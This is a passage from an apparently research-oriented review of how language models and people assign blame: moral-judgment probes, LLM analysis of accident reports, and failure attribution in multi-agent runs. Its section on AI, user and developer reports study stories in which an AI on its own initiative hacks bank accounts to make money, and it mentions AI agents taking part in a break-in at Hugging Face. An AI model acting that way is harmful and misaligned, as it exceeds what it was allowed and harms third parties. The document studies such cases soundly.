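The result for obligation has another possible explanation. In the constructed stories, an agent's role always determined whether they had a duty, so a probe might detect that someone is a parent or supervisor without detecting a duty to prevent the particular harm. Separating the two would require stories in which people with the same role have different duties.

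The experiments also don't test the path model's main prediction, that obligation matters more when the harm is unintentional, because they show only how each factor affects ratings on average.

### Control and counterfactuals

Of the five factors, control is the closest to counterfactual simulation, because it concerns whether the agent could have prevented the outcome. It also passed the fewest tests. This seems to fit the box-lifting results, in which language models gave too little weight to what each contestant could do.

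The connection is weak, though. Yu and colleagues stress that failing a test means there was too little evidence, not that the model ignored the factor. A model might represent control in a way that a simple probe can't capture, or combine it with other factors before reaching a verdict. In most of the constructed stories, control depended on the agent's role, which made control harder to study separately. The five models were also far smaller than GPT-4.

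A clear positive result would not have shown that models simulate alternatives either, because stories often include explicit details, such as a locked door, about whether someone could have prevented the harm.

A better test would leave the model to work out whether a check would have saved the money. In one version of the market report case, B has the accounts and an hour to spare, and a correction takes ten minutes to reach the client. In another, a correction takes two hours and everything else is the same. Researchers could then probe the model for the unstated fact and change it, as Yu and colleagues did with the five factors.

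### Knowledge, and what follows from responsibility

In psychology experiments, people generally judge someone who knew about a danger more harshly than someone who didn't. Language models can give knowledge even more weight than people do. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* describes tests of 12 models on stories in which two patients need the same kidney. Patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly, and patient A did none of these. The researchers ran some models with reasoning mode both on and off, giving 19 versions in all, and compared their answers with those of people in an earlier study.

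People and models held B almost equally responsible for the behavior itself, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The researchers then varied what B knew about the risk of kidney failure. People's ratings hardly changed. The models rated B about equally responsible whether B knew the risk or could easily have found out, but much less responsible if B had no easy way to know. Their ratings were about as low when a person or an AI had wrongly told B that the behavior was safe, with little difference between the two sources.

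People paid surprisingly little attention to B's knowledge, perhaps because they found it hard to believe that anyone could be unaware of the risks of smoking or heavy drinking. The models gave knowledge more weight than people did in these stories, but this difference may therefore not hold for less well-known dangers. The models' approach is also easier to defend, since someone who can't know about a danger has little reason to avoid it.

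People and models disagreed most about what should follow from responsibility. When asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose patient A, and most of the others chose to decide at random. Models chose A only 9.4% of the time with reasoning mode on and 24.7% of the time without it, and nearly all versions usually preferred a random choice. On a scale from 1 to 7, models rated the statement that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's behavior 5.6 on average, compared with 3.9 for people.

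The models were also much less likely than people to say it was B's own fault that B didn't get the kidney. Similar responsibility ratings therefore don't guarantee similar judgments of fault or similar decisions. This matters when a developer uses a model's responsibility ratings to decide which agent to correct or replace, because those ratings may match the developer's own even when the model's recommendation is quite different from what the developer would choose.

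### Sharing credit and blame with a partner

In the studies so far, the models judged other people. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), AI agents judged outcomes they had helped cause. Two agents searched for food as a pair, and each chose one of nine locations. Locations farther out offered more food but a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of the two choices and shared the result equally. Each agent then divided the credit for a harvest, or the blame for an attack, between itself and its partner. The researchers compared 400 pairs of agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

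People took more credit for successes than blame for failures, by an average of .081 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents did the same, but by only .031.

Both people and agents assigned themselves more responsibility when they had chosen a riskier location than their partner. The table shows how much their share of responsibility rose with each step farther out.

| Outcome | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
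| Harvest | .042 | .049 |
| Attack | .066 | .036 |

After a failure, people gave more weight to who had taken the greater risk, while the agents gave it less. Okada and colleagues connect this with the box-lifting experiments, in which language models' judgments also matched people's more closely for successes than for failures.

However, the game doesn't show whether the agents considered alternatives. Choosing a location farther out moved the pair toward danger, and a more cautious choice would have made an attack less likely. An agent could therefore assign more blame to the bolder partner by looking only at what each had done. To test whether agents considered alternatives, the researchers would need rounds in which the partners made the same choices but a more cautious choice would have prevented the attack in only some of them.

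All 800 agents were also copies of one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which the researchers instructed to be cautious, neutral or bold. Other models might divide blame differently.

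## Fault in written incident reports

Someone who reads a report of a real accident has only the facts that its writer selected, whereas researchers who write stories for an experiment can include every fact a participant needs. The reader of the report also knows from the start that things ended badly, and often sees the investigators' verdict. All of this can affect whom a person or a language model blames.

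### What a report leaves out

Suppose someone writes up the market report case like this:

> At 3:10 p.m., A entered the company's sales as 84 million. The figure in the accounts was 48 million. B's job was to check the figures, but B did not open the file. At 5:00 p.m. the report went to the client, who bought shares and lost $200,000.

A reader can easily imagine A typing the right figure or B opening the file. Either would have saved the money, so the reader will probably divide responsibility between the two. A second version of the report might include one more sentence: "The manager had set the software to send every report at five, checked or not, and had given B six other reports to check that afternoon." The reader can now also imagine the manager making the software wait for B, or giving B less to do. The events are the same in both versions, but only the second gives the reader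 a reason to hold the manager responsible.

Skill at simulation doesn't solve this problem. A reader could work out exactly what would have happened if B had checked and still never think of the manager. Two readers can also agree completely and both be wrong, because they rely on the same selection of facts.

Real reports have similar gaps. In *G-SHARE*, Xiao, Du and colleagues (2026) used language models to diagnose human errors in event reports from the Chinese nuclear industry. The models did much better when taken through the stages of an official nine-step procedure than when asked for an immediate answer. The remaining errors came partly from ambiguous narratives and from missing evidence about causes, which a procedure for reading reports cannot supply.

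### Knowing how it ended

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 with a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People told that the war had ended in a particular way rated that ending as more likely than people who didn't know the result did. They did so even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

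Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found outcome bias in experiments published in 1988. Participants thought worse of a decision to operate if the patient died than if the patient recovered, although the doctor had the same information in both cases. A bad result can be a reason to think a decision was risky if the reader doesn't know the odds, but these participants knew them.

Stedtler and Leventi (2025) add in *Who is responsible?* that people who know the outcome overestimate the causal links between events, which can lead them to blame victims.

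Counterfactual simulation does not protect against hindsight bias, because it starts from what actually happened, including facts that nobody knew at the time. It can show that opening the file would have saved the money, but not whether B had any reason to expect a mistake in it. To judge that, the reader has to start from what B knew, as Chockler and Halpern do when they define an agent's degree of blame.

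A language model could also pick up hindsight from the wording of a report. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for biased writing in news, lists signs such as the phrase "they should have known" and selecting early warnings while leaving out how uncertain people were. To separate the two influences, researchers could keep the wording of the market report case the same up to five o'clock, vary only whether the shares then rose or fell, and ask how careless B had been. The studies of incident reports described below did not vary the ending, so they don't show whether language models share either bias.

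### The last person to act

Accident researchers distinguish active failures, which are errors by the people doing the work, from latent conditions, such as poor design or understaffing, which make errors more likely or more harmful. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) describes the "Swiss cheese" model, in which a system has several layers of defense, each with weaknesses, and an accident happens when the weaknesses line up. B's missed check is an active failure, and the software that sends unchecked reports is a latent condition.

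The last person who could have prevented an accident is often easier to blame than the people who created the conditions for it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a 2018 accident in which an Uber automated driving system failed to recognize a cyclist and the car killed her. The safety driver took much of the blame, although footage from inside the car raised doubts about how well the driver could act as a backup. The driver may still deserve some blame, because a person can be careless even at a job that few people could do well.

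Language models, too, sometimes trace an accident no further back than the last person involved. Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025), in *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, asked ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, to analyze the 1990 accident on British Airways flight 5390, in which a cockpit window blew out because maintenance staff had fitted it with the wrong bolts. ChatGPT's first account of who controlled safety covered only the maintenance technicians and their procedures. It added the airline's quality control and the aviation authority only after the researchers brought them up.

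In *Advanced Crash Causation Analysis for Freeway Safety* (2025), a Llama model trained on traffic research named the driver's condition or behavior as the main cause in the example cases. In one, it treated clear weather and daylight as further evidence that the driver was at fault. Traffic researchers largely agreed with the model's analyses. But if a crash record has no entry for a badly designed junction or an employer's delivery schedule, neither the model nor the people checking its answer are likely to identify that factor as a cause.

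These examples don't show that models blame individuals more than human investigators do. Measuring the difference requires human labels that separate the two kinds of cause. *ConstructCIE* (2026), a dataset of construction accidents, has these labels, with one category for workers' lapses and another for managers' failures, such as not planning for foreseeable hazards.

In software, the part that visibly fails may also be far from the cause. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which examines how language models reason about failures in cloud systems, points out that a single failure can spread across many components.

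### Finding the official cause or judging afresh

A model can name the official cause of an accident without judging the accident for itself. *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (2026) describes a system that searches 13,329 tribunal rulings for accidents similar to a new one and bases its analysis on them. This may make its verdicts more consistent with earlier rulings, but if the tribunal tended to overlook shipping companies, the system would probably overlook them too.

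Training on official verdicts has a similar effect. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning*, trained a small Llama model on two-vehicle crashes in Michigan. For each driver, a police officer had recorded the single action that seemed most responsible for the crash, such as failing to yield. In 80% of test cases, the model chose the same broad class of action as the officer. This shows that the model learned how officers assign fault, but not that the officers were right.

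Agreement also depends on whether partial matches count. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) describes a model trained to classify the human factors in US aviation accidents. Training raised exact matches with the human classification from 4% to 18%, while partial matches, where the model found some of what the human analysts had found, reached 88%.

Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, came closer to testing fresh judgment. They gave four language models the narratives of 19 radiotherapy incidents but withheld the causes that a national expert panel had identified. Medical physicists, who didn't know which model had written which answer, compared the models' causes with the panel's and also judged for themselves whether each cause was correct.

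| Model | Model's causes that the panel also named | Panel's causes that the model found | Model's causes that physicists judged correct | Answers with unsupported details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 80% | 92% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 75% | 88% | 32% |
| Grok 3 | 61% | 72% | 82% | 29% |
| o3 | 66% | 69% | 77% | 61% |

The physicists accepted many causes that the panel had not named, so a model's answer that differs from the official analysis is not necessarily wrong. But they relied on their own experience to judge whether a cause was correct, and nobody tested whether removing it would have prevented the incident.

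One case was a routine alert in which nothing had gone wrong, but three of the four models still produced causes that the narrative didn't support. The fourth correctly gave no analysis, yet it failed on every one of the study's measures. A request for root causes implies that something went wrong, and a model may produce causes without checking whether anything did.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been summarizing causal hints in the narratives instead of working out the causes independently. The reports were also public, so the official causes could have been in the models' training data. *Before the Action* (2026) addresses the first problem more directly with a benchmark that separates the facts in safety investigation reports from the agency's analysis and requires every hypothesis to be supportable from the facts alone. However, the agency chose which facts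 to include, and may have done so with its conclusion in mind.

### Preventing a crash and causing it

Few systems that read incident reports simulate what would have happened otherwise. *CrashAgent* (2025) is an exception. It turns US crash reports into simulated traffic scenes. A language model then suggests how to change a vehicle's behavior, and the program tries different values until the crash no longer happens.

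*CrashAgent* found that simulating a crash is not enough to identify who started it, because the simulation doesn't include traffic law or right of way. If two cars collide at a junction, either driver might have avoided the crash by braking earlier, but only one may have had a duty to give way.

Here too, separate software runs the simulation, so this is not evidence that a language model simulates what would have happened otherwise when it reads a report and blames a driver.

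### Details that change a verdict

Chen and colleagues edited their crash records to see which details affected the model's answers. Marking one driver as distracted made the model more likely to predict general unsafe driving. Changing a driver's age to a teenager's greatly raised the predicted probability of violations such as speeding or failing to stop in time.

A driver may be at fault for being distracted but not for being young, and age doesn't show how this particular teenager drove. The model may be using a real pattern in the officers' records, but a pattern across thousands of crashes is weak evidence about a single crash. Chen and colleagues call the edited records counterfactual scenarios, but the model only classified a new description, without working out whether an older or more attentive driver would have avoided the crash.

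Single words may also matter. In *CrashSage* (2025), a model that predicted crash severity gave the word "intoxication" a lot of weight even though the report ruled out intoxication. The model may have been reacting to the word alone, or it may have correctly used the fact that nobody was drunk.

The most systematic evidence on wording comes from everyday moral conflicts, not from incident reports. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered the content or wording of such stories and recorded how often the models' verdicts changed:

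| Original verdict | Changed after the alteration |
|---|---|
| No one at fault | 54.0% |
| Everyone at fault | 50.6% |
| Narrator at fault | 29.8% |
| Other person at fault | 8.9% |

Verdicts that blamed one person were much more stable than verdicts that divided the blame or blamed no one. If this also holds for accidents, models will be least reliable when several people and conditions contributed.

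Models also blamed narrators more when the narrators criticized themselves, and self-justification tended to increase blame too. Staff often write reports about incidents they were involved in, so a nurse who writes "I should have noticed" might receive more blame than a colleague who made the same mistake and described it neutrally. Researchers could test this by giving models pairs of incident reports that differ only in that sentence.

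### An AI system, its user and its developer

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) studied how people judge cases where an AI system causes harm and its user or developer might share responsibility. It used stories that read like short investigation reports. In the first, a user, Henry Brown, asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Fifty people rated the AI as more of a cause than Brown (80 against 42 out of 100) and more to blame (78 against 45).

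In one version of a second experiment, Brown ordered the AI to hack the accounts. The ratings reversed, with 87 for Brown's blame and 47 for the AI's. Yet people thought the losses were about as unlikely to have happened without Brown as without the AI, so the difference in blame must have come from something else, such as who chose to commit the crime.

Another experiment added the AI's developer to the scenario. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had discovered in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway. In the version where Brown asked only for money, the developer had failed to test the AI properly, and Brown had left it unsupervised. The last column shows how likely people thought the losses would have been without each party's contribution.

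| Brown's request | Party | Cause | Blame | Losses without this party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the accounts | Brown | 86 | 88 | 59 |
| Hack the accounts | AI | 54 | 49 | 24 |
| Hack the accounts | Developer | 78 | 78 | 29 |
| Make money | Brown | 38 | 36 | 57 |
| Make money | AI | 73 | 68 | 19 |
| Make money | Developer | 82 | 82 | 28 |

Brown's blame fell by about 50 points between the two versions, while the counterfactual rating hardly changed. People blamed him most when he ordered the hacking, although they thought his absence would have made the least difference in that case. Perhaps they expected another user to give a similar order eventually. A language model could match people's blame ratings in these stories without simulating what would have happened otherwise.

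People judged the developer about as harshly for skipping proper tests as for ignoring the results.

The amount of technical detail may also matter. In a further experiment, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Brown's rating as a cause was only 25, although he did nothing different. Carro and Lagnado compare this with 51 in the second experiment, but that story also mentioned his political ambitions. The fairer comparison is with the first experiment, which left them out and gave 42. Against that same baseline, adding the developer barely changed Brown's rating (42 to 38), so there is little evidence that blaming developers reduces the blame on users.

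In all five experiments, participants from the UK and the US judged at most three parties in versions of one story. Real incidents can involve many more. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR published an investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many AI agents took part, and no single one was obviously pivotal. If the others would have carried on without any given agent, the break-in was overdetermined. To find what would have prevented it, a reader would have to imagine changing something that affected all the agents, such as what they could access or who was watching them. The reader can do this only if the report describes those conditions.

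## The decisive error in an agent's run

A trajectory usually leaves out less than an incident report, because software records the agents' actions and messages as they happen, while a report's writer chooses what to include. But a failed run may contain several mistakes, some of them harmless, so researchers have to decide which mistake counts as responsible for the failure before they can build and test a judge for these records.

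### Fault as a correction that would have worked

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* defines fault by a counterfactual. In the systems it covers, exactly one agent acts at each step. Let τ be the trajectory of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t. We replace the mistake with a correct action, leave all earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones "accordingly to ensure correctness". If τ′ is the changed trajectory, the mistake is a decisive error when

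Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

A mistake can be the decisive error only if correcting it would turn the run from a failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the decisive error, and the agent that made it as responsible for the failure.

This is a "but for" test for single steps, with an added rule that only the earliest decisive step gets the blame. In the market report case, A's typing error came first, so A is responsible and B is not, although B's check would also have saved the money. Even without that rule, the definition would have trouble with omissions like B's, because it only allows for correcting a step that took place, such as a coordinating agent sending out the unchecked report.

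### How three experts labeled 184 failures

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs on questions that take several steps to answer. Of these runs, 126 have 5 to 10 steps and use a small team of agents that a program assembled for the question. The other 58 have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents.

Three experts on AI agents spent about 84 hours in total labeling the runs. Each labeled a third of them and marked the labels they were unsure of, which made up 15% to 30% of each expert's labels. They then discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, and checked one another's work.

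The experts judged from the logs and did not rerun the systems with a correction, and their guidelines didn't ask what a correction would have changed. If several agents had made mistakes, the experts were to choose the agent with "the most serious mistake" and then find the step where it happened. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose an agent. An expert following these instructions might pass over an early, unremarkable mistake whose correction would have saved the run. A judge that applied the formal definition perfectly could therefore disagree with the experts' labels.

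### Three ways to question a judge

The researchers tried three ways of asking a language model which agent made the decisive error and at which step. The table shows how often GPT-4o, now an old model, agreed with the experts. The figures are averages over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question in the prompt.

| Method | What the judge does | Right agent | Right step |
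|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | Reads the whole record and names an agent and a step | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step | Reads one more step at a time and stops at the first error | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | Chooses the half of the record with the error, then repeats | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and a different method was best at identifying the decisive step, at 14.2%. A judge that reads the whole run can compare the agents, while one that reads step by step can concentrate on each action but may stop at a harmless mistake. In the longest runs, all three methods almost never found the right step.

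Results have improved a lot since 2025. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) traces back from the final answer through handoffs and repeated content to find the steps that contributed to it, then gives the judge detailed records of those steps and a brief overview of the rest. In *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the judge maps how each step used earlier ones. The table shows the results of both methods on Who&When.

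| Method | Judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once, rerun by Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

These figures pool all 184 runs, so short runs count for more than they do in the 2025 averages. Long runs are still difficult. DeFA found the labeled step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps. On LongRCA, a newer benchmark of 1,140 failures that average 156 steps, Luo and colleagues reached 23.6% at best.

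### Two mistakes in one run

The formal definition depends on what happens after the correction. Suppose a team of agents has to work out how many years a bridge was open. It opened in 1926 and closed in 2010, so the correct answer is 84. At step 3, a search agent reports that it opened in 1936. At step 7, a calculating agent subtracts 1936 from 2010 and makes an unrelated slip, getting 64 instead of 74, so the team answers 64.

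| After the correction | Correct only step 3 | Correct only step 7 | Decisive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other steps stay as they were | 64 | 74 | None |
| The same agents carry on | 84, if the slip does not recur | 74, unless an agent notices the wrong year | Step 3, if the slip does not recur |
| Every later step is correct | 84 | 74, or 84 if an agent rechecks the year | Step 3 |

If all other steps stay as they were, no single correction prevents the failure, so there is no decisive error. Keeping the other steps fixed is also unnatural, because the calculating agent would still subtract 1936 after reading 1926.

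If the same agents continue the run after the correction, the result is a probability. Suppose the calculating agent would make its slip again in three out of ten continuations. Correcting step 3 would then make the run succeed 70% of the time. A developer who repaired the search agent would see this success rate, but the formal definition allows only success or failure.

The wording "to ensure correctness" best fits an ideal continuation. Assuming one makes step 3 the clear answer, but it overstates what repairing the search agent would achieve, because the calculating agent might still get the sum wrong.

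Assuming an ideal continuation can also make a harmless mistake count as the decisive one. Suppose that at step 2 the search agent misspells the bridge's name, finds nothing and immediately tries again with the right spelling. If we correct step 2 and make every later step correct, the run succeeds. Step 2 is therefore the earliest decisive error, even though the misspelling had no effect on the answer and an expert looking for the most serious mistake would ignore it.

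*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the definition for failures that no single correction would repair. For these, the decisive error is the mistake whose correction reduces the failure most. To estimate this, a language model writes a fully corrected version of the run, then predicts how the run would end if every step up to a certain point were correct and the rest stayed as they were. Each step's score is how much closer the predicted answer gets to the right one when that step is corrected along with all earlier steps, compared with correcting the earlier steps alone. In the bridge example, the answer stays at 64 until step 7 is correct and then becomes 84, so step 7 scores highest.

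The choice matters in real runs too. In one run from Who&When, the agents had to find a missing character in a short program. A web-searching agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, a coordinator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up an answer from them at step 12. Wang and colleagues name step 12 as the decisive error because they judge that correcting step 8 or step 9 alone would not have fully repaired the run. But correcting step 8 would have been enough if every later step had been correct.

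### Comparison with shared responsibility

Models of human responsibility can give each agent a share, which a single decisive error can't do. In the bridge example, each agent would become pivotal if the other's mistake were corrected, so under Chockler and Halpern's measure N is 1 and each agent has a responsibility of 1/2. This corresponds to the reading in which all other steps stay as they were, except that neither mistake is decisive under that reading, while both agents are partly responsible under the measure.

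Letting the same agents carry on is closer to Gerstenberg's counterfactual simulation model, in which a judgment is based on the share of simulations that end differently. That share would be about 0.7 for the search agent and close to 0 for the calculating agent, because the wrong year would make the answer wrong even if the subtraction were right.

If we assume an ideal continuation and choose the earliest error, the search agent gets all the responsibility and the calculating agent gets none. People would probably disagree, because both agents had to get their part right, and people in Lagnado and colleagues' team game held each player more responsible under that requirement. The calculating agent also had the numbers it needed and made its mistake independently of the search agent.

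A developer may still find the earliest error a useful place to start repairs. But it is a poor basis for judging each agent's reliability, because an agent that tends to err later in a run will seem more reliable than it is.

### Asking for the alternative in words

With the simplest prompts, a judge has to find a mistake, and it can do so without considering whether correcting it would have helped. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes research on what causes failures from methods that only find behavior that accompanies them. Several recent methods try to identify causes by prompting the judge to reason about a correction.

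Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, ask for three things in a single answer:

1. Abduct: infer the hidden reason for a suspicious action, such as a false assumption.
2. Act: state the smallest correction, including exactly what the agent should have done.
3. Predict: describe the next three to five turns after the correction and decide whether the task would have succeeded.

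The judge does this for each suspicious action and names the earliest one whose correction it predicts would have made the run succeed. In the bridge example, it might guess that the search agent had found the date of a renovation, replace 1936 with 1926 and describe the subtraction. Its verdict would then depend on whether it describes the calculating agent making the same mistake again, which the three instructions don't settle.

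*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentLocate, in which a judge looks for the earliest step at which an ideal action would have reversed the failure. A language model then reviews the judge's answer three times, each time with a different style of prompt. Each review includes its own answer and a confidence level, and the method selects the answer with the highest total confidence. The researchers then train the judge on these reviews. With GPT-4o as the judge, this raised step accuracy on the short runs from 11.9% with the plain all-at-once prompt to 31.0%.

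DeFA applies a similar test at the end of a longer process. A language model first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then lists suspicious steps and traces how their effects spread. For each plausible candidate, it judges whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point, and whether the run would have succeeded if it had continued from there. In one run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A web search agent retrieved a table at step 12, an assistant overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the team answered five instead of six at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the error, because the table from step 12 contained the film.

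None of these judges reruns the task with the error corrected. Xia and colleagues state that their judge only approximates the corrected run by reasoning about the record. The same model analyzes the failed run and predicts the corrected one, so a misunderstanding of the run can affect both the analysis and the prediction. If the judge wrongly assumes that a later agent would have noticed the error, it will predict success and may report high confidence. Replay would check the prediction by having the agents continue from the correction.

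### How much the instruction helps

Weng and colleagues and two other groups have tested the *Abduct, Act, Predict* method. 

The table compares step accuracy with the plain all-at-once prompt and with the three-part prompt.

| Tested by | Judge | Short runs, plain | Short runs, three-part | Magentic-One, plain | Magentic-One, three-part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 16.7% | 47.5% | 12.1% | 29.3% |
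| Luo and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.8% | 45.2% | 3.4% | 20.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | 12.7% | 50.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.7% | 50.0% | 3.4% | 29.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Average of six models | 20.8% | 21.0% | 3.7% | 8.3% |

Luo and colleagues found large gains, while Wang and colleagues found almost none on the short runs. Something other than counterfactual reasoning may explain part of the difference, because Weng and colleagues also numbered every step. Without the numbers, their method's accuracy in naming the step fell from 47.5% to 17.8% on the short runs, barely above the plain prompt's 16.7%, while its accuracy in naming the agent hardly changed. A judge may find the right mistake and then miscount the steps. Weng and colleagues tested the effect of the numbers only with their own prompt, so their main comparison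 doesn't show how much numbering would help the plain prompt.

Their ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, are more informative. With the numbers in place, removing the prediction lowered step accuracy by 7.1 percentage points on the short runs (about nine of 126 cases) and 12.1 points on the Magentic-One runs (about seven of 58). The Magentic-One result is uncertain because the same design scored 29.3% here but averaged 23.1% in another of their comparisons. Weng and colleagues also disclose that an AI system did about 95% of the work on the paper, including the experiments, and advise readers to evaluate the findings critically.

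In one test, Luo and colleagues gave the judge the complete record and their own prompt, which told it to separate the origin of an error from its later repetition, take account of recoveries, and consider what a correction would have changed. Step accuracy was 37.0% with DeepSeek, compared with 17.4% for the all-at-once prompt, and 39.1% with GLM, compared with 9.8%. The prompt clearly matters, but this test can't separate the effect of the counterfactual part from that of the rest.

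The other ablations don't isolate the effect of asking whether a correction would have worked either. When Deng and colleagues withheld the links showing how errors had spread, DeFA's step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%, even though the judge chose from the same steps. But every version still asked whether a correction would have worked. Wang and colleagues removed the stage that estimates the effects of corrections, but they also removed the search through nearby steps that relies on it. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 points on the short runs and 3.4 points on the Magentic-One runs, or about two cases in each set.

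These results suggest that telling a judge to predict the effect of a correction helps somewhat. They don't show that the judge's predictions are accurate, because the researchers scored only the step it named.

Xia and colleagues also found that their judges often wrongly blamed agents that verify or retrieve information late in a run, and suggest that earlier mistakes first become visible there. This resembles the tendency to blame the last person who could have prevented an accident. But these agents were also among those most often at fault, so a judge that blames them is often right.

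### Whether a failure has one culprit

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) question whether a failed run always has a single decisive error. For their benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently read 289 failed runs. They marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, gave a reason and described what the agent should have done. Unlike the experts who labelled Who&When, they did not have to agree on one answer.

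Of the steps marked by at least one of the three experts, 56.1% were marked by only one, 27.8% by two and 16.2% by all three. Some of this disagreement concerns what a good run would have looked like. In one example, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first and faults the step where they start writing code, while another analyst considers starting with code reasonable. The two imagine different alternatives, much as two people can mean different things by "had B checked".

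In and colleagues queried each model three times and ranked the steps by how often it marked them. They compared this ranking with the experts' using a score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the steps with the most expert agreement are near the top of the model's ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored .44 on the Magentic-One runs and .79 on the shorter ones, compared with .13 and .31 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies raised the best scores to about .50 and .82.

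In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look bad by accepting only one answer. That is probably part of the explanation, since a judge that names step 7 in the bridge example has found a real mistake. But their score also gives partial credit, which exact matching doesn't, so the two sets of results are hard to compare. Some of the disagreement among the experts may also have arisen because some marked more steps than others, not because they viewed the failure differently.

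The number of experts who mark a step doesn't measure how responsible that step was for the failure. A step marked by two of three experts might be a decisive error that is easy to miss, or an obvious error that did no harm. If experts disagree about whether a particular correction would have saved the run, replaying the run with that correction can help settle the question, but it can't settle which approach the agents should have taken.

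## Checking consequences or recognising surface cues

Most studies of failure attribution don't replay any runs. They score a judge by how often it names the labeled step, and a judge can do that from surface cues, without working out what the mistake led to. For example, the agent may have written something odd at the faulty step, or most faulty steps in a benchmark may come near the end.

### Errors planted at a known step

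*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Who&When, uses deliberately inserted errors to establish which step was at fault, instead of relying on experts' opinions. The researchers replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, cause an error there and let the agents carry on. The benchmark has 12,326 failed runs, based on 26 other benchmarks in three modalities, including text and video. Each label has some counterfactual support because the original run succeeded without the error, but a single success doesn't prove that the agents would always have succeeded.

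*ReCast* reports how three language models from 2026 did on 1,251 of the text runs. When they read the whole run at once, they named the right step 21% to 33% of the time, compared with 26% for a random guess. When they read one step at a time and stopped at the first error, they were right 60% to 64% of the time. The benchmark's design probably helps the step-by-step method, because everything before the planted error comes from a successful run. The first mistake a judge notices is therefore usually the planted one, and the judge doesn't need to consider what it led to.

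### Four tests for surface cues

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, propose four tests of whether a high score requires a judge to compare the faulty step with the rest of the run:

1. Input restriction: give a simple program only part of each record, such as the text of one step, and see whether it can predict the label.
2. Cue following: move or reword the cue, leave the error where it is, and see whether the judge's answer changes.
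3. Residual accuracy: score the judge only on the runs that the simple program gets wrong.
4. Aggregation: change the mix of runs or the scoring rule, and see whether the same judge still comes out ahead.

They began with two agent systems from Who&When Pro that record the agent's written reasoning. ALFAgent plays a text game about finding and moving household objects, and smolagents has a larger set of runs, 3,276 in total. The simple program was a classifier that scored each step separately, based on which words it contained, and chose the highest-scoring step.

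| What the classifier could read in each step | Right step, ALFAgent | Right step, smolagents |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 100.0% | 91.9% |
| Reasoning only | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| Everything except the reasoning | 21.2% | 72.1% |

On the same 311 ALFAgent runs, GPT-4.1 found the faulty step 58.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 found it 57.2% of the time.

In one run, the agent had to put a cellphone in a desk but decided that a CD would do. A reader could spot this mistake from that step alone. In another, the agent declared at step 8 that a book "has been accounted for", although it had noted at step 7 that the book wasn't in the drawer. A reader has to compare the two steps to see that the claim is false. The classifier couldn't compare them, yet it chose step 8. It relied on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". It still found 98.4% of the errors after Xu and Gao deleted stock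 phrases such as "repetitive loop".

The wording at these steps may reveal the mistake itself, or it may be a trace of the instruction that the benchmark's makers added to the agent's prompt to cause the mistake. Xu and Gao's tests can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a perfect score on these runs doesn't show that a judge compared any steps.

ALFAgent has an even simpler cue. After the planted error, its runs record the agent's actions but not its reasoning, so choosing the last step with any reasoning is correct in 310 of the 311 runs.

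### Moving the cue

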